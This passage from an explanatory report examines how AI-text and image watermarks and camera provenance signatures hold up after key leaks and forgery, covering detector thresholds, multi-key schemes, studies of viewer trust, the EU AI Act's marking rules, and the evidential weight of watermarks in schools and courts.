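Dao and colleagues also recommend a stricter threshold that doesn't require guessing what people will submit. For a target rate α, the detector reports a mark only if the probability of getting such a high score by chance is at most α²/4. For a target of 1%, that is 0.0025%.

If the average false-positive rate over all keys is 0.0025%, at most one key in 200 can have a rate above 0.5%, because a larger share of such keys would by itself push the average above 0.0025% (0.5% of 0.5%). So the company has at most a 0.5% chance of drawing one of those keys, and any other key wrongly flags at most 0.5% of texts. These two limits add up to the promised 1%.

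In the tests, no key exceeded 1.5% on any kind of content at this threshold. But the threshold also makes the detector miss more of the company's own output, as the table shows for texts of 1,000 tokens.

| Scheme | Missed at the usual threshold | Missed at the stricter one |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain, as rebuilt by the team | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Maryland | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Gumbel-max | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| SynthID-Text, simpler detector | 2.2% | 6.6% |
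| GaussMark, which adds noise to the model's weights | 0.6% | 10.6% |

These figures can't be used to rank the schemes, because different language models wrote the texts. When one model wrote all of them, the loss was small for every scheme, though it grows as texts get shorter. A company with ten keys would have to test each one even more strictly, at one in four million, to keep the same guarantee at 1% for all ten together.

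The method relies on a formula for the scores of unmarked text, so it can't fix the calibrated SynthID-Text detector. Estimating such a strict threshold from samples would take at least 40,000 passages for each key, and the estimate would still fail if people submitted text unlike those passages.

It makes sense for a company to test a few spare keys in advance and store them well away from the one in use, so that it does not have to spend days testing a replacement after a leak while forgeries circulate.

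### Using several keys at random

Aremu and colleagues propose a design that makes forgery harder before any key leaks. The company has r secret keys and picks one at random for each response. Its detector tests for all of them and accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one matches. No match means the text isn't the company's, and two or more matches suggest a forgery.

The rule relies on how attackers learn a watermark from samples. An attacker who collects thousands of responses gets a mixture of r patterns, and a forgery based on that mixture tends to trigger several keys at once.

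Suppose a forgery has the same probability p of triggering each of r keys, and the keys respond independently. Its chance of triggering exactly one key, and so passing, is r × p × (1 − p)^(r−1). With four keys, a crude forgery with p = 0.05 passes 17% of the time, while a strong one with p = 0.9 passes 0.4% of the time because it nearly always triggers too many. The attacker does best at p = 1/r, where the chance of passing is (1 − 1/r)^(r−1). For four keys, this maximum is 42%, no matter how many samples the attacker has collected.

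A 42% limit is weak protection, and adding keys barely lowers it. The limit is 39% with eight keys and never falls below about 37%. Four keys did better than this in tests. Attackers who learned from 10,000 samples passed harmful text off as the company's 64% to 87% of the time against a single key, but 15% to 26% of the time against four. The success rate of a second attack, which trained a model to imitate the marked text, fell from 82% to 6% on one set of harmful requests and from 74% to 1% on another. With four keys, the detector wrongly rejected about 3% of genuine responses.

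The bound no longer holds once a key is stolen, because it assumes that the attacker can't tell the keys apart. A thief with one key can mark a text with that key alone. At the study's settings, the remaining three keys would match by chance less than 1% of the time, so nearly every text that triggered the stolen key would pass as genuine.

Using several keys limits the damage from a leak. If a thief takes one of four, the watermarks on about three-quarters of past responses still rely on secret keys, and the company can retire the stolen key and continue with the others. This works only if the company stores the keys separately, because a breach of a server that holds all four would expose them together. Each server might hold one key, with requests assigned to servers at random. The stolen key would also help the thief study the others, because the thief could use it to identify and discard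 a quarter of the collected samples. Someone with three of the four keys could isolate the samples made with the last one and study its pattern alone.

An attacker may be able to do some of this sorting without stealing anything. When the researchers told an attacker which key had produced each training sample, forgery succeeded up to 65% of the time. Attackers who had to group the samples themselves reached 62% against a scheme with one fixed list of favoured words, and 45% against SelfHash. Both rates are above the 42% bound, which doesn't cover attackers who can separate the keys.

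Using several keys can also make an honest user's work look forged. Someone who builds an essay from three of a chatbot's answers will usually combine several keys. With four keys chosen at random, all three answers would share a key in only one essay out of 16, so a detector that could read each part clearly would find several keys in the other 15. Aremu and colleagues recommend reporting such cases as needing review, not as forgeries. The company could instead use the same key for a whole conversation, but then an attacker could collect all the samples they needed from one long chat.

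### Publishing half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues use two keys so that outsiders can check a text themselves. At each token, the model chooses at random which key to follow. The company publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret, and it can run a fuller check with both.

The secret half also helps reveal tampering. In untouched text, the two keys should produce similar scores. A forger who uses the public detector as a guide raises only the public key's score, which leaves an imbalance. To judge whether an imbalance is suspicious, the company's software takes the difference between the two scores at each token, randomly reverses the signs of these differences 50,000 times, and counts how often the resulting total is as large as the real one.

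The table shows the results when a forger edited human-written answers and could see the public key's score for every word. The fourth column gives the share of forgeries caught among those that had passed the check with both keys.

| Words changed | Passed the public detector | Passed the check with both keys | Caught by the tampering test | Escaped both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 3.0% |
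| 10% | 56.3% | 22.8% | 19.3% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 99.3% | 84.9% | 77.9% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.0% |

Light edits often fail to fool the company's detector, and heavy edits leave an imbalance large enough for the test to catch. A forger who knows about the test can aim for the range in between, and up to 44.7% of forgeries escaped this way in the adaptive attacks.

The tampering test is much less effective against watermark removal. It caught 97.1% of successful removals in which the attacker used the public scores to change a fifth of the words, but only 0.4% of those made by paraphrasing without the scores, which weakens both keys' signals equally. Since paraphrasing already removes most text watermarks, the secret half is mainly useful for exposing forgeries.

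Outsiders get a weaker detector, because only about half the tokens follow the public key. It missed 9.0% of the model's unaltered answers, compared with 1.7% for the detector that uses both keys. The tampering test can also flag an honest user's text as forged. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flagged 0.17% of nearly 6,000 untouched answers.

If the secret key leaked too, a forger could raise both scores together and leave no imbalance. The company could then replace the secret key alone without breaking the public detectors that other people had installed, but those detectors would still accept forgeries. Anyone who needed a reliable answer would have to ask the company.

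### Watermarks that anyone can check

A watermark containing a digital signature would avoid this dependence, because anyone could check it with a public key that could not be used for forgery. Milis and colleagues consider such designs impractical so far.

Part of the difficulty is that text has little room for a signature. A common elliptic-curve signature is 512 bits long, and the model has to encode all of it in its choice of words. A single wrong bit also makes the signature fail completely, whereas a statistical watermark only weakens as people edit the text. Adding bits to correct errors makes the message even longer. Milis and colleagues cite work by Fairoze and colleagues (2025) showing that a robust version can exist in principle, but building one would require a far more durable way of embedding bits in text.

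Post-quantum signatures would make the shortage of space worse. The smallest signature in ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, is 2,420 bytes, nearly 38 times as long as the elliptic-curve one.

Even with a practical version, a leak would do harm, because a thief with the private key could sign anything. The company would again need a way to tell signatures made before the leak from those made after it. A date in the hidden message would not be enough, because a thief could write any date there, as with the signing time that a camera records. Only a date from an independent time-stamping service would help, and that service's signature would also have to fit in the hidden message.

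Milis and colleagues attribute another approach to Liu and colleagues (2024). It trains separate neural networks to add and detect a text watermark, so the company can publish the detector without the embedder. Its security depends on how hard it is to work out the embedder from the detector, rather than on a well-studied mathematical problem.

### Learned watermarks without a key

Many image watermarks have no separate key that their owner could change, only a trained encoder and decoder. Deng, Nakra and Wu (2026), in *Position*, criticise this practice in watermarks for 3D scenes as "security by obscurity", because someone who obtains the detector's trained weights can adjust a file directly until the detector gives the answer they want. Defenders of the practice argue that a private detector makes keys unnecessary and saves the work of generating, storing and rotating them. Four of the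 six systems that Deng and colleagues reviewed relied on public detectors.

In 2000 and 2001, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music industry project, let outsiders submit recordings to a watermark detector. The detector itself had not leaked, and researchers didn't know how the marks worked and had no unmarked originals, but they repeatedly learned enough from the detector's answers to evade it.

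With no key to change, a company whose decoder leaked would probably have to train a new decoder and a matching encoder. It would then have to repeat its tests against cropping, compression and other changes, and check that the new decoder rejected marks made for the old one. If the watermark were as widely used as SynthID, the company would also need to keep the old decoder for the billions of images already in circulation. Running both decoders would raise the false-positive rate by an amount nobody could calculate in advance, because two networks trained on similar pictures may make some of the same mistakes.

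Some learned watermarks have a part that can serve as a key. Meta's VideoSeal hides a 256-bit string, which Dao and colleagues treat as the key in their tests. The owner can change the string without retraining anything, but this would achieve little after a leak of the network that reads the strings, because anyone with that network can recover the new string from a marked picture. Stable Signature's 48-bit string is harder to replace, since the owner has to retrain part of the image generator. A new string also needs checking, because the network that reads it outputs some bit patterns more often than others, even for unmarked pictures. Up to 11.9% of random strings had false-positive rates above 1.5%, depending on the kind of picture.

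Deng and colleagues want designers to add a real key that would secretly determine where in a file the mark goes and how the detector combines the evidence. Stealing the software would then not be enough to forge or remove marks reliably, and the owner could respond to a leaked key by changing it. The researchers demonstrate an older technique that uses three keys this way, but its detector has to compare each suspect file with the unmarked original. A film studio can keep its originals for this, but an AI company would have to store an unmarked copy of every picture its users generated.

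## What a positive verdict is worth once marks can be forged

A teacher or editor who gets a positive verdict needs to know what share of flagged texts came from AI. That share depends on the detector's false-positive rate, how common AI text is and, once a key has leaked, how many people are forging the mark.

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 (10%) are AI-made. It correctly flags 900 (90%) of those. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 9 of the 9,000 texts that people wrote. So 900 of the 909 flagged texts, or 99%, are AI-made.

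Then the key leaks, and forgers put the mark on 5% of the human texts, or 450. The detector flags all 450, about 9 of the other 8,550 human texts, and the same 900 AI-made texts as before. The AI-made share of the 1,359 flagged texts falls to about 66%, so about a third of the accusations would be false, although the detector has not changed. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of forgery.

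| Human texts with a forged mark | Flagged texts that are AI-made |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% |
| 1% | 90.1% |
| 5% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 49.8% |

A stricter threshold hardly helps. Even if the detector never flagged a human text by chance, the share of flagged texts that are AI-made would rise only from 66.2% to 66.7%, because nearly all the wrongly flagged texts are forgeries. Removing marks also makes a positive verdict less reliable. If people paraphrased half of the 900 detectable AI texts until the mark disappeared, only about half of the flagged texts would be AI-made. A positive verdict is also less reliable where AI text is rare. If 1% of the texts were AI-made instead of 10%, the share of flagged texts that are AI-made would be 90% without forgery and 15% with it.

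The value of a valid camera signature depends on the share of validly signed pictures that show a scene that was in front of the camera. While the keys are secret and cameras sign only what they capture, nearly all of them do. A signature is practically never valid by accident, so there is no equivalent of the detector's nine chance errors, and almost every false verdict comes from a forgery. The share therefore depends on how many forged pictures there are for each genuine signed one. A handful of forgeries would barely change it among millions of signed holiday photographs, but would lower it a lot if few photographers used the feature, or if a newsroom checked only sensational pictures, which forgers have the most reason to make.

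### Why verifiers rarely know the forgery rate

A company can measure its false-positive rate by running the detector on text it knows people wrote. It can't measure forgery that way, because forgers choose which texts to mark and a good forgery scores as high as real output. The company could count flagged texts that provably have a human author, but it would mostly find the careless forgeries.

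An average forgery rate over all texts can also mislead, because forgers might concentrate on leaked documents and politicians' statements. Even if only one human text in 10,000 had a forged mark, a journalist who checks those kinds of text could face a rate of 5% or more. Forgery also becomes more worthwhile as people give the verdict more weight, so a rate measured before schools or courts relied on a detector might not hold afterwards.

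Checking a second mark can restore some of the lost confidence. If a picture has both a valid camera signature and an AI company's watermark, something is wrong with one of them. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) treats such a disagreement as a concrete reason for a reviewer to investigate. A procedure in *Media Integrity and Authentication* would miss the disagreement because it doesn't require a watermark check once the signed manifest is valid and the hash matches. This saves effort while signing keys are secret, but after a theft it would skip the check most likely to expose an AI image signed with the stolen key.

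### How viewers read valid, incomplete and invalid credentials

Most people will see a credential as a small icon on a picture in a social media feed, perhaps with a word such as "invalid", and will not calculate how much it is worth.

An early experiment by Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, tested how people react to these icons. The 595 participants, about half in the US and half in the UK, viewed nine images and videos in an imitation Twitter feed twice, first without provenance information and then with it. Each time, they rated on a five-point scale how much they trusted each item to give reliable information, and how far they agreed with a claim about what it showed.

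About half the participants saw only normal credentials in the second round. The others also saw items marked "incomplete", meaning that an editing program had failed to update the record, or "invalid", meaning that someone had tampered with it. The researchers did not explain these words, to imitate how people would first see them on a real site. The table shows how trust changed between the two rounds in the mixed feeds.

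| Credential | Item matched its claim | Item did not match its claim |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

A normal credential barely raised a truthful item's rating, while an invalid one lowered it by more than a point out of five. The invalid-credential warning also reduced agreement with true claims by 1.24 points.

Each participant saw only two items marked invalid, so the figures in the bottom row come from very few pictures and videos. Everyone also saw the plain feed first, and rating an item twice could by itself change the answer. Comparing the two groups avoids the second problem. For one genuine news article, the change in trust was 1.13 points lower among people who saw an invalid credential than among those who saw a normal one. For another genuine article, marked incomplete, the difference was 0.48 points.

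Feng and colleagues think people confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. Participants' comments support this. One suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with a harsher phrase such as "unreliable source", although a record can be incomplete for innocent reasons. Another was unsure whether "invalid" meant that the item had failed the check or that the check itself had malfunctioned. Yet participants rated their own understanding of the icons at 4.11 out of 5 on average. The researchers found no evidence that it mattered which of three icon designs they used, or which of four names, such as "Content Credentials" and "Content History".

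Credentials let participants look up how a picture had been made, which lowered their trust in deceptive composite pictures by 0.65 to 0.75 points. That benefit depended on an accurate record, but a forger with a signing key could supply a false one.

Items with normal credentials also earned 0.08 points more trust in the mixed feeds, where they appeared alongside bad credentials, than the same items did in feeds where every credential was normal. If this small effect exists outside the experiment, a wave of revocations could make any forgery that still passed verification look slightly more trustworthy.

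*Signals of Provenance* (2025) studied how sighted and blind people deal with provenance indicators. Some designs in the 2023 experiment showed a problem only by changing the icon, which a blind reader would miss unless the software also described the change in words. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) studied whether crediting works as a trust signal for AI-generated content, using images of conflict. The researchers either made the images themselves or used ones that journalists had identified as AI-generated or altered, so the study is weak evidence of what happens when a genuine photograph loses its credentials.

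### Honest photographers and convenient denials

After a mass revocation like Nikon's, a viewer may see the word "invalid" on an unaltered photograph. In the 2023 experiment, that word indicated tampering, and people treated the picture accordingly. A more accurate message would be that the manufacturer had withdrawn the certificate because of a security fault, and that the signature could no longer confirm where the picture came from. This message would plausibly do less harm to the photographer, but the experiment did not test it.

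*Media Integrity and Authentication* recommends withholding low-confidence results from users who might trust them too much. Showing no label might have been better for the Nikon photographers than showing a red one, but it would also have hidden the warning from people looking at a forgery. A news editor choosing between two pictures would want to know that one came from a compromised system.

The normal credentials in the 2023 experiment all gave accurate histories, and nobody told the participants that a key had been stolen or that cameras were signing false pictures. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would keep trusting valid signatures after such news, or whether they would also lose trust in unaffected cameras. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same valid credentials and telling one group about a leak.

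Someone who wants true evidence dismissed could exploit these reactions. Feng and colleagues warn that malicious actors might make records incomplete or fill a feed with red "invalid" icons. If a video showed an official taking a bribe, the official's supporters could circulate a copy with a damaged record, or one with an AI company's watermark added using a leaked key.

After a well-publicised leak, the official might not need to touch the file and could correctly point out that a forger might have made the signature. The best reply would be a trusted time-stamp from before the leak, or other footage of the same event. The 2023 experiment measured reactions to labels, not to a public denial, so it doesn't show how many people would believe the official.

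### What EU rules require

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems to use marking methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible. It does not mention keys or breaches. A regulator could argue that a mark anyone can forge is no longer reliable and that the provider must therefore act, but the text does not expressly require this. Because the paragraph applies only to such providers, it would not cover the theft of a key from an ordinary camera.

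AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking requirement, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), adopted in July, define the scope of these obligations. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the practical commitments on marking. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate.

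The table compares the steps that would matter in a leak with what the Code asks of AI providers.

| Step | Commitment in the Code |
|---|---|
| Keep signing keys confidential | Yes, unless the setting makes it impossible |
| Keep watermark keys confidential | Indirect, through protection of the detector |
| Test marks against forgery | Yes, including attacks that copy a mark |
| Report a compromise | None stated |
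| Revoke a compromised certificate | None stated |
| Replace a compromised mark | Only a general duty to correct shortcomings |
| Warn people who relied on the mark | None stated |

The exception for signing keys covers cases such as a model that runs on the user's own computer, where the provider can't reliably hide a key from the user. Signatories must follow good cybersecurity practice for detectors if uncontrolled access could compromise the mark. They must also correct shortcomings that they or an outsider have substantiated, but the Code sets no deadline. A company could therefore replace a leaked watermark key without announcing it and arguably meet the Code, while a school went on treating matches with the old key as proof. Other laws, such as data protection laws, may still require the company to report the breach.

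Some of the Code's commitments could also hinder recovery from a leak. A signatory may retire a detector only if the replacement still finds previously marked content. That is reasonable after an ordinary upgrade, but after a leak it means the new detector must keep recognising a mark that forgers can make. The signatory could comply without misleading users by reporting matches with the leaked key separately, with a warning. The Code already requires results to be clear and to show whether they rest on metadata or a watermark, so users could at least discount the kind of mark that the leak affected.

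Another conflict is over access to detectors. Bontcheva and colleagues encourage limiting how many requests a detector accepts, to defend against attackers. But signatories must give fact-checkers, researchers, schools and several other groups free access with no limit on volume. Someone who took over a university account could use it to practise forgeries, and the company would have to spot the attack from the pattern of requests rather than their number.

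Users must be able to download a detector's result as a signed file that contains a hash of the content and a time-stamp. This commitment has nothing to do with leaks, but it may be the most useful one in a later dispute because the file could supply the date that a watermark lacks. If someone had checked an essay in February and kept the signed result, they could show that the mark was there before the key leaked in March. This works only if the key that signed the result is still secret and the result names a detector whose behaviour at the time is known.

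California's AI Transparency Act is separate from the EU texts, so determining whether it requires companies to protect their keys or disclose a compromise requires its own legal analysis.

### Marks as evidence in courts and schools

People who reject watermarks as evidence may end up relying on worse evidence. Dao and colleagues point out that detectors such as GPTZero and Pangram, which learn to recognise AI text from examples, offer no guaranteed false-positive rate. Earlier detectors of this type flagged essays by non-native English writers far more often than those by native writers, and OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy. For some watermarks, though, a statistician can calculate how often the signal would appear by chance.

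Forgery is also less likely when a student hands in an essay directly. A forger would have had to alter it beforehand, perhaps through a shared document or a proofreading tool, and few people have both the opportunity and a reason to do so. Even if 5% of human essays had forged marks, a positive verdict would raise the probability of AI use from 10% to 66%. That is a good reason for a teacher to ask how the student wrote the essay.

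A positive verdict is a poor reason to suspend a student. Even without forgery, a false positive rate of 0.1% adds up over the many thousands of essays in a large school system, and the real rate for a particular key may be higher than advertised. Dao and colleagues advise great care with positive results when the stakes are high. Their stricter threshold protects against chance matches, but a forger with the key could exceed it on purpose.

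Disputes of this kind have already reached the courts. Dao and colleagues cite early lawsuits, including one in which a business student sued Yale over a year-long suspension and denied the alleged use of AI.

A genuine watermark can also lead to an unfair result. In *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, Masnick (2026) objects that a label showing only that someone used AI groups legitimate uses with dishonest ones. He notes that non-native English speakers and some disabled people may have good reasons to use these tools. A school would still have to establish what the student used AI for and whether the school's rules allowed it.

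The student might not be able to check the verdict. Under the Code, companies may restrict text watermark detectors to verified experts, because the results can be misleading. The list of those who can get access includes educational organisations but not accused students. A school could then hold evidence that the student could not test, unless the school arranged for an independent expert to repeat the check.

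The motive for forgery is stronger in court cases, because one side may gain a great deal from a false document or from discrediting a true one. A signature reliably time-stamped before a known key theft still gives a court something definite to examine. But Golaszewski and colleagues say that some of C2PA's advocates have overstated what it does, and a judge who had seen only the publicity might treat a valid signature as proof that an event took place.

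Credentials can also name a person. Masnick quotes a report by the human rights group WITNESS, which describes a filmmaker whose editing software attaches her name to a clip she means to submit anonymously. WITNESS warns that regulation makes such links harder to contest. If a signing key leaked, a forger could make a journalist look like the source of a file she had never seen.

*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* argues that people should be able to inspect and challenge provenance claims, especially when someone's rights are in dispute. For a watermark, this would mean giving the accused person the detector's score and threshold, and asking the company which key matched and whether it knew of a leak. Drafts and editing history could also support or contradict the verdict, and they don't depend on the key.

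The AI company may have better evidence than any of these if it keeps a log of its output, which the Code makes optional for signatories. A forged text would have the right watermark but would not be in the log, so a complete log could expose a forgery even after the key had leaked. To protect privacy, however, the Code requires signatories to limit how long they keep logs and to delete them securely once they have served their purpose, so the entry that could clear a student might be gone before the hearing.
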